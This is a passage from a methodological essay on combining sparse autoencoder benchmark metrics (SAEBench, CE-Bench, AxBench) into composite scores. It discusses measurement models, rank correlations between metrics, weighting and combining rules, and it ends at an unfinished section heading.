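An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses to compare several language models at once. The mixed-effects model treats each score as an overall mean plus effects for the language model and the group of questions, plus noise. Using a single variance for all the groups requires less data, but it is only an approximation if scores are more strongly correlated within some groups than within others. For SAEs, one would also need a term for datasets that favor a particular SAE, since an effect shared by all SAEs cancels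 when they are compared.

Intervals that leave out such sources can be much too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with their paraphrases for this reason. It cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. An interval calculated from such standard errors and meant to contain the true value 95% of the time would contain it only about 57 to 76% of the time.

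The right width for the interval also depends on the question. It has to include the variance between datasets if someone is choosing an SAE for new texts, but can leave it out if they only want to know which SAE is better on SAEBench's own datasets. In both cases the interval holds for one fixed set of weights, so two users with different weights can get narrow intervals that favor different SAEs.

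## Whether the metrics measure one thing

A narrow interval around a composite score shows only that the score is repeatable, so the score can still mean very little. Averaging the metrics cancels some of their errors if they are all imperfect measures of one underlying quality. If they measure different qualities, averaging sets how much of one makes up for a loss in another, such as how much reconstruction must improve to offset a one-point drop in interpretability.

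### Reflective and formative measurement

Psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, has names for these two cases. In a reflective model, an unobserved quality $\eta$ causes the scores:

$$y_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how strongly metric $i$ depends on the quality, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects its score. In a formative model, the measured items make up the quality instead. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* gives a formula of this form:

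$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots + \zeta$$

The last term, $\zeta$, stands for contributing causes that nobody measured. A composite score is the simplest formative case and has no $\zeta$, because the formula defines the score completely.

Medicine has examples of both. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* discusses two questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and the EQ-5D. The PHQ-9 asks about nine symptoms of depression. Depression plausibly causes all of them, so the answers should rise and fall together. The EQ-5D covers five aspects of health, including mobility and anxiety. A broken leg reduces mobility without necessarily causing anxiety, but a summary of someone's health should include both.

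In the reflective model, if every score has a variance of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between metrics $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. Metrics that all improve with the quality must then correlate positively, and one that correlates with none of the others probably measures something else. The formative model doesn't predict how the metrics correlate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 AI benchmarks, gives the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition that need not correlate. Weak correlations between the parts of such a score don't necessarily mean poor measurement.

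Strong correlations don't prove the reflective model either, since longer training could improve several unrelated qualities. Psychometricians also disagree about whether formative measurement is sound. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) describe their paper *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* as a minority report.

Both readings of SAEBench are in use. Chanin takes the reflective reading, calling the metrics proxies and defining an SAE's quality as how well its latents' directions align with meaningful features. Karvonen and colleagues argue that users prioritize different aspects, which is a formative reading because it treats the metrics as different goods. The choice matters most for a metric that disagrees with the rest. On the reflective reading, that metric is probably a bad instrument and should be dropped, but on the formative reading, it may be the only measure of something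 a user needs.

Two metrics that measure different qualities can disagree completely without either being faulty. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, compared three methods that explain an image classifier by picking out example images. The methods ranked in opposite orders on how representative and how diverse their examples were. Averaging the two ranks gives a three-way tie, so the composite score doesn't show which method is best for someone who needs diverse examples.

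### How much the SAEBench metrics agree

To measure agreement, Chanin ranked the SAEs on each metric by their average score over a training run, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of metrics. The correlation is 1 if both metrics put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Chanin left out metrics with an SNR below 1.

For the four SAEs with deliberately different designs, the average correlation was +0.44 over 30 metrics. For the four similar Matryoshka SAEs, it was +0.08 over 17 metrics. Among the Matryoshka SAEs, sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents had a correlation of −0.4, although the two metrics differ only in the number of latents the classifier uses.

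With four SAEs, a single correlation proves very little. If $d$ is the difference between an SAE's two ranks, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10},$$

and only 11 values are possible. Two unrelated metrics would give −0.4 or lower in 9 of the 24 possible orders, or 37.5% of the time. One near-tie can also change the result a lot. Suppose one metric ranks four SAEs 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 4, 3, 1, which gives −0.4. If the first and last SAEs are almost level on the second metric and swap places, the correlation becomes +0.2. Even perfect agreement happens by chance once in 24 times.

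The averages contain more information, but less than 30 independent metrics would provide, because many of the metrics are versions of the same test. Suppose the 30 metrics were six families of five versions each, with identical rankings within a family and no agreement between families. The average correlation would be +0.14, because 60 of the 435 pairs would agree perfectly. With the same six families, an average of +0.44 would imply a correlation of about +0.35 between families. The average correlation among six unrelated metrics exceeds about +0.31 only one time in twenty, so the agreement is probably real, but +0.35 is only slightly above that threshold.

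For the similar SAEs, an average correlation of +0.08 could arise by chance even if all 17 metrics were independent. Part of it may also come from four reconstruction measures that rank these SAEs identically. If all four are among the 17, as seems likely, the remaining pairs of metrics average only about +0.04.

The correlation could have fallen from +0.44 to +0.08 even if the metrics all measure the same quality. Under the reflective model, if quality has variance $\tau^2$ among the SAEs and each metric adds its own variation with variance $\sigma^2$, the correlation between two metrics is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma$ unchanged, reducing the standard deviation of quality, $\tau$, to a third would produce this fall. The correlations are therefore compatible with one quality that is hard to detect among similar SAEs, and also with several qualities that all suffer when an SAE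 is bad.

Luck in training is a poorer explanation for the low agreement. Every metric ranked the same four finished Matryoshka SAEs, all from one training seed. If luck made one of them better, metrics of a single quality should all have ranked it higher.

Under the reflective model, one can calculate how much averaging helps. If $n$ equally good metrics have an average correlation of $r$ with each other, their mean has a correlation with the underlying quality of

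$$\sqrt{\frac{n r}{1+(n-1)r}}.$$

With six metrics, this is 0.91 for $r = 0.44$ and 0.59 for $r = 0.08$. The similar SAEs would need about 49 metrics to reach 0.9. Averaging therefore works best on SAEs that are already easy to tell apart. Six metrics are far too few for the small design changes that most SAE research compares, even under the interpretation most favorable to composites.

### A test against known features

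Agreement between metrics doesn't show that they are right, because they could share the same mistake. Chanin's synthetic activations allow a more direct test because their 16,384 underlying features are known. About two thirds of these features form trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is. Most features are rare. The 35 SAEs cover five designs at seven levels of sparsity, with L0 from 15 to 45. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed it has room for roughly the 4,096 most common features.

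Two measures score how well the latents recover the true features. The first, here called the match, pairs each learned direction with a different true direction and averages how closely the pairs align. The second, firing accuracy, measures whether each latent is active exactly when its best-matching feature is. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with both measures. "Combined" concepts join two or three features. For example, "the letter L" might join capital L and lowercase l.

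| Metric and concepts | Latents used | Correlation with the match | Correlation with firing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single | 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.70 / +0.76 / +0.49 | +0.31 / +0.46 / −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined | 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.48 / +0.68 / +0.87 | +0.47 / +0.37 / +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / +0.46 / +0.60 | −0.69 / −0.57 / −0.49 |
| TPP, features the SAE has no room for | 10 / 100 / 500 | +0.42 / +0.75 / +0.71 | −0.03 / +0.36 / +0.25 |
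| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | +0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 | +0.41 / −0.34 / −0.42 |

With 35 SAEs, a correlation beyond about ±0.33 is unlikely to be chance, though this threshold is approximate because SAEs of the same design resemble each other. Sparse probing generally correlates well with the match, most strongly on combined concepts with 16 latents. TPP with ten latents is uncorrelated with the match. TPP also correlates more strongly with the match on features that the SAE has no room for, where a good metric should show no correlation. SCR goes from fairly good to bad as the number of latents increases. Even with ten latents, it ranks the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

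The way SCR works probably explains this. A perfect SAE represents a simple concept with one latent, but the test always switches off a fixed number of latents. If it switches off ten, up to nine of them represent something else, and if it switches off 500, nearly all do. An SAE that spreads the concept over many latents loses less unrelated information, so it can score higher.

Quality has more than one component even in this artificial setting. As L0 rises, firing accuracy falls steadily on four of the five designs, while the match stays level or rises slightly. TPP with 500 latents correlates at +0.60 with one measure and −0.49 with the other. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either measure, which seems too lenient, because a metric that responded only to L0 could pass by tracking whichever one moved in the same direction.

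The results may also depend on the synthetic data. Chanin repeated the test on three variants, changing how often features are active or how much their strength varies. The correlation between SCR with ten latents and the match was +0.90, +0.30 and −0.10. The audit treats these differences as too large to be explained by noise from the choice of test tasks, but each variant had only five trained SAEs. With so few, the measured correlations can easily differ this much even if the true correlation is the same in all three variants.

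The correlation also depended on how many examples SCR used per step when training its classifiers. It was +0.79 with 16 examples and +0.54 with 64, over a group of 39 SAEs that included the perfect one and three deliberately damaged ones.

Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this test can't include them. A composite of all six metrics would therefore contain two that nobody has checked against known features.

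### What a wrongly signed metric does to a sum

Suppose each metric $i$ has a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r_i$ with the true quality. If two metrics have nothing in common apart from that quality, their equally weighted sum has a correlation with it of

$$\frac{r_1+r_2}{\sqrt{2+2r_1r_2}}.$$

The next table starts with sparse probing at +0.87 and adds one other metric, using the correlations with the match. The calculation uses rank correlations as if they were ordinary ones, so the results are approximate.

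| Metric added to sparse probing | Its own correlation | Correlation of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | 0.86 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | 0.24 |

Adding a useful metric to a better one makes little difference here, but adding an irrelevant metric adds noise, and adding one with the wrong sign cancels most of what sparse probing measured. More runs reduce random noise but can't correct the sign. Precision weighting makes the error worse if the wrongly signed metric is very repeatable, because it gives that metric more weight.

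A correlation of −0.64 is as informative as one of +0.64, so the metric could in principle be reversed, but only if we knew the sign of the correlation in language models, where there is no list of true features to check against. Assuming that the sign from synthetic data carries over is risky. TPP with 500 latents improves with the match to true features on synthetic data, but on Gemma-2-2b it fell during training for all four SAEs.

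On the formative reading, a negative correlation with feature recovery isn't necessarily an error. Someone who only wants to remove gender bias from a classifier by switching off 500 latents could reasonably choose the SAE that does this best. SCR would then measure performance on that task, and its correlation with feature recovery would be irrelevant. The negative correlation becomes a problem when SCR is used as a proxy for general SAE quality.

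### Reading a model and editing it

The SAE with the intact encoder and the shuffled decoder shows that SAEBench measures at least two different desirable properties. Chanin's scores below come from the reduced configuration, with three runs per SAE.

| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
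| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The first three metrics use only the encoder, so they test whether a person can read information from the latents. The other three change latents and measure the effect, which also requires a working decoder. Chanin counts the drop on all three as well outside the noise, but this is doubtful for TPP. TPP dropped by 0.042, while its standard deviation on the intact SAE is 0.029 and the minimum reliable difference for three runs each is slightly larger than the drop, at about 0.048.

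Someone who wants an alarm that goes off when the model processes a certain topic could use the shuffled SAE as easily as the intact one, but the shuffled SAE is useless to someone who wants to edit the model's behavior. When scores are normalized with the random SAE's scores as the floors and 1 as the ceiling, the shuffled SAE averages 0.21 and the intact one 0.35. The composite therefore rates the shuffled SAE at about 60% of the intact SAE's value, which is too low for the first user and too high for the second.

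*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a psychometric audit of an AI safety benchmark, raises the same problem for language models. Equal totals can hide a large gap between two models in one kind of behavior, and someone who cares about that behavior can't use the total to pick the safer model.

An average within the reading group is easier to defend than one across both groups, but the defense still depends on whether the metrics in that group measure the same thing. The shuffled SAE scored the same as the intact one on all three because none of them uses the part that changed, so the test doesn't show whether they agree on other SAEs.

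### Earlier evidence from image attribution

Researchers had the same difficulty with saliency maps, an older way of explaining image classifiers. A saliency map scores each pixel's relevance to the classifier's answer, and a good one should identify the pixels that the classifier actually used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) used reliability tests from psychometrics to check whether the metrics measure this. The tests used one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images, with four methods for making maps and an edge detector that ignores the network.

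Of the three metrics tested, one removes the most relevant pixels first, which should make the classifier's confidence fall quickly. Another removes the least relevant pixels first, which should make confidence fall slowly. The third, faithfulness, removes pixels individually and correlates each pixel's relevance with the resulting fall in confidence.

The first two metrics ranked the methods in opposite orders, and the edge detector was among the best on the second. For each method, the table gives their correlations over 10,000 images. Lower scores are better on the second metric, so its signs are reversed to make positive values mean agreement.

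| Pair of metrics | Sensitivity analysis | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness, least relevant first | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Most relevant first, least relevant first | −0.28 | −0.53 | −0.77 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Most relevant first, two ways of replacing pixels | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

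The negative correlations probably overstate the conflict between the metrics. They are calculated across images, and the classifier easily loses confidence on some images whichever pixels are removed first. That alone improves a map's score on one metric and worsens it on the other. The opposite rankings of the methods are better evidence of a conflict, since every method was tested on the same images.

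Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether a metric ranks the methods consistently from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. The highest value was 0.48, and they note that values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. They present these results as an example of what can go wrong and do not claim that the results hold for other networks.

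*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 14 methods and eight datasets. Most pairs of metrics again had low correlations. On ImageNet, versions of the same metric that masked pixels differently had correlations of 0.54 to 0.92, so the choice of metric mattered more than the choice of masking. SAEBench is less consistent, since the relationship between SCR and the truth reverses when only the number of latents changes.

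Some pairs of metrics had strong negative correlations, mostly pairs in which one test removes the most relevant pixels and the other removes the least relevant. Gevaert and colleagues consider such pairs redundant and suggest running only one of the two to save computing time. This makes sense because either result predicts the other. But if higher is better on both metrics, adding them in a composite cancels most of what they measure.

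They also recommend choosing metrics that rank methods consistently across images but correlate weakly with each other. Someone building a reflective scale would instead look for items that correlate, because shared variation is the evidence for a common quality. Low correlations help only if the metrics measure different things that all matter. The advice therefore suits a profile or a formative composite, and following it would make an average harder to interpret as a measure of one quality.

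*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) takes up the psychometric approach and adapts the usual classification metrics by defining which parts of a saliency map's feature importance are correct. This provides an outside standard for judging maps, which correlations between metrics cannot provide.

Circuit research offers a more recent check of a score against an outside standard. A circuit is a small part of a model thought to perform a task, such as completing a range of years. The usual score, faithfulness, compares the model's output with the circuit's output after replacing the signals from everything outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits by how often each gave the model's own answer on new prompts, or the correct answer for the year task. Among circuits found by four automated methods,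 the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on this test in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

In a separate test on edited versions of known circuits, the error rate for the year task was 4.4% when the replacement signals came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. The version with zeros put more than half the pairs in the wrong order, so it behaves like a metric with the wrong sign. Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the replaced signals, since the circuit then receives inputs it normally would not. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors.

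The outside standard also takes its replacement signals from other prompts, so it isn't fully independent of the score. This could make the 4.4% too optimistic and the 53.4% too harsh.

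## Choosing weights and a combining rule

Combining metrics that measure different qualities requires deciding how much of one quality makes up for a shortfall in another. This means choosing weights and a rule for combining the weighted scores. Benchmark authors have chosen both in very different ways, and some of their choices are much better justified than others.

### What a weight asserts

In a weighted sum, the weights set exchange rates. Suppose we divide each metric by its range $R_i$, the distance from its floor to its ceiling. A gain of $\Delta_i$ on one metric then exactly offsets a loss of $\Delta_j$ on another when

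$$\frac{w_i\,\Delta_i}{R_i} = \frac{w_j\,\Delta_j}{R_j}.$$

If a composite gives equal weight to automated interpretability and SCR with ten latents, and scales each with Chanin's random SAE as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the ranges are 0.306 and about 1. A gain of 0.01 in automated interpretability then offsets a loss of about 0.033 on SCR. Anyone who says that the two metrics "matter equally" has accepted this rate, probably without realizing it. A researcher who labels latents by hand may find it reasonable, while one who removes biases from classifiers may want a rate closer to the reverse.

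In a geometric mean, the weights apply to percentage changes in each score instead of changes in points. The 16k Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.820 on automated interpretability and 0.287 on SCR. At equal weights, a gain of 0.01 on the former offsets a loss of only 0.0035 on the latter, about a tenth of the loss it offsets in the sum. Both composites use equal weights, so the weights mean little without the normalization and the combining rule.

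### Stated weight and actual influence

A metric's weight also differs from its influence on the ranking. *Ratings and Rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) measures influence as the share of a composite's variance that one component accounts for by itself. When the relationship is linear, this share is the squared correlation between the component and the composite. In the five composite indicators examined, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, this share often differed greatly from the stated weight.

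Differences in spread are one reason equally weighted metrics can have unequal influence on a composite. Suppose two uncorrelated metrics each have a weight of 50%, and the SAEs' scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 on one and 0.10 on the other. The metric with the larger spread accounts for 96% of the composite's variance. Even doubling the smaller spread would hardly affect the ranking.

Correlation between metrics is the other reason that influence can differ from stated weight. Suppose a composite gives a third of the weight each to sparse probing, sae-probes and RAVEL, all three have the same spread, and the two probing metrics correlate perfectly with each other but not with RAVEL. Probing then accounts for 80% of the variance and RAVEL for 20%, although their stated weights are 67% and 33%. The composite counts one property twice, and because variance depends on the square of the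 combined weight, the 2:1 imbalance becomes 4:1. Cutting each probing weight to 25% and raising RAVEL's to 50% would give probing and RAVEL equal influence.

It is easy to overweight some metrics by mistake when averaging SAEBench results. SAEBench runs SCR and TPP with six different numbers of latents each and sparse probing with three. Together with the five other metrics, that makes 20 numbers. Averaging all 20 would give 60% of the weight to SCR and TPP, just because they have more settings. Results for the same metric at different settings are near-duplicates, but averaging them still reduces noise, so the usual solution is to average within each group first and then weight the groups.

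Paruolo and colleagues found that correlations between components often prevent any set of positive weights from giving each component its stated importance. Negatively correlated metrics are a particular problem. If two metrics have equal spread and a correlation of −1, their average is the same for every SAE, so neither affects the ranking.

### Trade-offs between the SAEBench metrics

Karvonen and colleagues found that changing an SAE's L0 or dictionary size, its two main settings, improves some metrics at the expense of others. The choice of weights can therefore change which SAE ranks first.

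| Metric | Raising L0 | Widening the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Often worse | Better |
| Reconstruction | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Less of it | More of it |
| TPP | Better | Worse on the Gemma Scope SAEs |
| SCR | Often best at moderate values | Worse for most designs |

RAVEL scores also improve with L0. Both RAVEL and TPP scores were best at L0 values above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to represent several concepts with few active latents, which makes the concepts hard to separate. RAVEL's results may have a simpler explanation, because its test runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, whereas the SCR and TPP tests typically add it back. RAVEL scores could therefore rise with L0 partly because reconstruction improves, in which case a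 composite that includes both RAVEL and a reconstruction metric partly counts reconstruction twice.

For width, the suspected cause is feature splitting, in which a concept with one latent in a small dictionary gets several narrower ones in a large dictionary. Each narrow latent is easier to describe, but switching off a few of them removes less of the concept. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts side by side, largely avoid this problem. As width increases, their absorption worsens only slightly and their SCR scores generally improve.

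SCR might also fall because the test switches off a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 500 and report that designs without a hierarchy still got worse, although the caption of their chart lists the basic ReLU design among those that improved. Chanin's figures for the two Gemma Scope SAEs suggest that the number matters, since the narrower SAE scored higher with 10 latents switched off and the wider one scored higher with 500.

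Too little training could explain some of the rest. All dictionary sizes saw the same 500 million tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues think larger dictionaries in particular may benefit from more. But the pattern also appears in Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries reach a million latents. Its wider SAEs did better on reconstruction and automated interpretability and worse on absorption, SCR and TPP, for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

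In practice, the weights therefore determine which L0 and width score best. A wide SAE with many active latents will score highest when most of the weight is on reconstruction, while a narrower one will usually score highest when the composite emphasizes SCR.

### How far a strength can offset a failure

The combining rule determines whether the exchange rates between metrics stay fixed or change as a metric gets worse. The next table applies five rules to three invented SAEs. Each SAE is scored on three equally weighted metrics, normalized so that 0 means useless and 1 means perfect. The constraint rule picks the SAE with the highest score on the first metric among those that score at least 0.40 on the third.

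| Rule | Steady (0.60, 0.60, 0.60) | Lopsided (0.95, 0.95, 0.20) | Mixed (0.90, 0.65, 0.45) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Lopsided |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | Mixed |
| Harmonic mean | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.62 | Mixed |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Steady |
| Constraint, then one objective | 0.60 | Excluded | 0.90 | Mixed |

The arithmetic mean always trades one point for one point, so two excellent scores can hide a near failure. The harmonic mean is the number of metrics divided by the sum of the reciprocals:

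$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/x_i}$$

A small score pulls $H$ down so far because its reciprocal is large. For the lopsided SAE, a small gain on the weak metric offsets a loss 4.75 times as large on a strong one under the geometric mean, because 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. Under the harmonic mean, that ratio is squared, so the gain offsets a loss about 23 times as large. Under the minimum, no gain on the strong metrics makes up for any loss on the weak one.

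With a constraint, the exchange rate instead depends on which side of the threshold an SAE is on. An SAE that scores below 0.40 on the third metric is excluded however well it does on the others, and one that scores above 0.40 gets no credit for the excess. Raising the threshold to 0.50 would exclude the mixed SAE and make the steady one the winner. People can often state the lowest performance they would accept even when they have no idea how to set a weight, so a constraint can be practical even if it seems crude.

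The right rule depends on how the qualities work together in use. An arithmetic mean suits qualities that can substitute for each other. If the failure of one part makes a tool useless, the harmonic mean or the minimum describes it better. Both require a scale on which zero means failure. Chanin's random SAE scores 0.744 on sparse probing and 0.694 on automated interpretability, and the harmonic mean of those raw scores is 0.72, with no penalty because neither score is near zero. The minimum also tends to be too low when metrics are noisy, because it picks whichever one happened to come out lowest.

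### A weight fitted to another benchmark

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, score an SAE's interpretability without asking a language model to judge it. They use 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. The two stories in a pair describe opposites, such as an extremely powerful computer and a device that can't compute anything. For each story, they average every latent's activity over all the words, which gives two vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$. The contrastive score $c$ is the largest entry of $|V_1 - V_2|$. The independence score $u$ is the largest entry of $|V_1 + V_2 - \bar{V}|$, where $\bar{V}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all pairs. The final score is

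$$c + u - 0.25\,s.$$

Gulko and colleagues call $s$ "sparsity", but they treat it as a penalty, so it presumably rises with the number of active latents, as L0 does. They added it after early experiments in which interpretability fell as $s$ rose. They tried several values for its multiplier and kept the one that agreed best with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores on 48 SAEs.

| Formula | Pairs of SAEs in the same order as in SAEBench | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
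|---|---|---|---|
| $c + u$ | 70.1% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| $c + u - s$ | 75.5% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| $c + u - 0.25\,s$ | 77.3% | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Random scores would put 50% of the pairs in the right order. The 48 SAEs form 1,128 pairs, so changing the multiplier from 1 to 0.25 corrected 20 of them. Many of these pairs share an SAE, and the search for a multiplier used the same 48 SAEs as the evaluation. The study's other 45 SAEs can't serve as a check because they have no published SAEBench scores. A single fitted number is unlikely to produce the whole improvement by chance, but the evidence that 0.25 is better than 1 is weak. The comparison also doesn't test $s$ alone. SAEs with low L0 tend to be more interpretable in SAEBench, so a count of active latents might do fairly well without any stories.

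The multiplier of 0.25 works like a regression coefficient. It was chosen so that an easy measurement predicts a more demanding one, not to express anyone's view of how much sparsity is worth. This is a respectable way to set a weight, and one can test it on new SAEs. However, the composite can then be no better as a measure of interpretability than the score it predicts, and an SAE with random weights gets 0.694 on a reduced version of that score.

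The units of the sum are unclear too. The paper describes rescaling each vector of differences to run from 0 to 1 before taking its largest entry. Taken literally, that would give every SAE a score of 1. But in the paper's worked example, $c$ is 109.3 and $u$ is 195.9, so those values can't have been rescaled this way. Without knowing the units of $c$, $u$ and $s$, a reader can't tell what trade-off the weight of 0.25 implies. Adding $c$ and $u$ with equal weights also counts some activity twice, because a latent that is active in only one story of a pair, and hardly ever elsewhere, contributes about the same amount to both scores.

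### A harmonic mean for steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of steering a language model, which means making it work a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. One way is to increase the activity of an SAE latent. A judging language model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. The answer's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them is zero.

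Wu and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it heavily penalizes a poor result on any one rating, which suits this task. An unsteered model typically answers the question fluently but never mentions the concept, so it gets 0 for concept, 2 for instruction and 2 for fluency. The arithmetic mean would give it 1.33 out of 2. A model steered so hard that it only talks about the concept could get the same score, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2. Oversteering is a real risk, because stronger steering lowered the instruction rating for every method tested. The harmonic mean gives both models zero.

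Of the 27 possible combinations of ratings, 19 contain a zero and score 0, and the others score 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The average therefore depends mostly on how often a method avoids a zero. SAEs averaged 0.165, so between 8% and 17% of their answers must have had no zero. Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, averaged 0.894, so between 45% and 89% of its answers must have had no zero.

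The score also depends on whether the ratings are combined before or after averaging over answers. Suppose half of a method's answers get ratings of 2, 0 and 2 and the other half get 0, 2 and 2. Every answer fails on one rating, so each has a harmonic mean of 0, and the average is 0. Averaging each rating over all answers first would give 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. AxBench combines the ratings for each answer first, which is right here because a user needs all three qualities in the same answer.

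The harmonic mean makes the result sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly gives a perfect answer a zero for the concept, the harmonic mean falls from 2 to 0, whereas the arithmetic mean would fall to 1.33. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) lists several answers that got a zero even though they were on or close to the right topic. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate some qualities more generously than the language model did, though the trial found no clear evidence of bias.

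Jørgensen and Hansen dispute AxBench's result for SAEs. They relabelled latents using tags from Stack Exchange posts and picked the latents that best matched a tag. On several of the site's forums, SAE steering then came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, but still trailed prompting. The comparison with LoRA is a bit generous to SAEs, because the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's concepts. Prompting also did better on the new labels than on the old ones, so the new labels were probably easier.

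To find out whether their labels were correct, Jørgensen and Hansen used the concept rating alone, because the overall score also reflects abilities of the particular model. Most of the gap between SAE steering and prompting disappeared on this rating, which suggests that the labels were largely right and that much of the remaining gap comes from damage to the rest of the answer. The overall score alone would not have shown where the problem was.

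AxBench also tests how well each method detects concepts in text, and Wu and colleagues sensibly keep this result separate from the steering score. When they used labelled examples to choose which SAE latent should stand for a concept, average detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, but average steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Adding the two scores would show a large improvement, which would mislead someone who only wants to steer.

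### A constraint for unlearning

SAEBench's unlearning score is the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology, subject to the constraint that accuracy on four unrelated subjects stays above 0.99. Karvonen and colleagues include only questions that the model originally answers correctly under every ordering of the options, so both accuracies start at 1. This makes the threshold easy to interpret, because the model must keep more than 99% of the unrelated answers it originally had right.

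The limit is easy to understand but abrupt. A setting that cuts biology accuracy to 0.30 and keeps 0.989 of the accuracy elsewhere doesn't count, while one that only cuts biology accuracy to 0.80 and keeps 0.991 does. Because the score takes the best of 16 settings, it also favors those that reach a low biology accuracy or narrowly pass the threshold by luck. Karvonen and colleagues present 0.99 as the limit of acceptable side effects but don't derive it, and someone who had to remove the knowledge whatever the side effects would set it lower.

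The constraint can also leave scores too close together to rank. Gemma Scope SAEs from the last layers tested scored near zero on unlearning at every width, so none of them unlearns well within the limit, and the scores don't indicate which comes closest.

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), limits how much it combines. It has separate leaderboards for methods that find circuits and methods that find where a model stores a particular variable. For circuits it has two scores, one for how well the circuit performs the task and one for how closely it matches the full model. Each score averages a single measure over circuits of many sizes. A circuit can outperform the full model on the task and therefore match it badly, and an average of the two scores would obscure this.

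### The case for one number

A team that will use only one SAE has to rank the candidates, and so does an automated search like the one Cirstea proposed. Anyone who chooses between SAEs with different strengths is weighting those strengths in some way, and it seems better to write the weights down than to rely on a vague impression.

A clear target also helps progress. On AxBench's overall score, prompting scored about five times as high as SAEs, and nobody could dismiss the result by citing another metric. Sixteen months later, Jørgensen and Hansen could measure their improvement on the same scale.

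Readers will combine the scores even without a published composite, and benchmark developers do so too. Karvonen and colleagues write that Matryoshka SAEs do best on five of eight metrics, a count that weights each metric equally. They also recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable balance between the metrics, which requires some view of how much each metric matters, although they state no weights. A published composite that accounts for floors and duplicates might well be better than readers' own rough averages.

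The need to choose a method justifies a score only for a particular purpose, because a team that edits models has no use for a ranking that suits a team that monitors them. A common target can also hinder progress. SAE research already had one, reconstruction quality at a given sparsity, and Karvonen and colleagues describe how most work on new designs aimed at it and could miss problems such as absorption. Matryoshka SAEs look slightly worse than others by that standard, so a field that relied on it alone might have discarded them. A composite of eight metrics would be harder to satisfy with one trick, but developers would still look for the easiest points. They might find them in SCR with 500 latents, which gave higher scores to worse dictionaries on synthetic data.

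The argument about readers is harder to answer, because a bad private average is worse than a good public one. But a public score carries more authority, and it spreads one group's trade-offs between metrics to people who never considered them. Gulko and colleagues suggest using their composite as a lightweight filter while an SAE is still in development, and say that a final evaluation should report several metrics.

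### Weights from data

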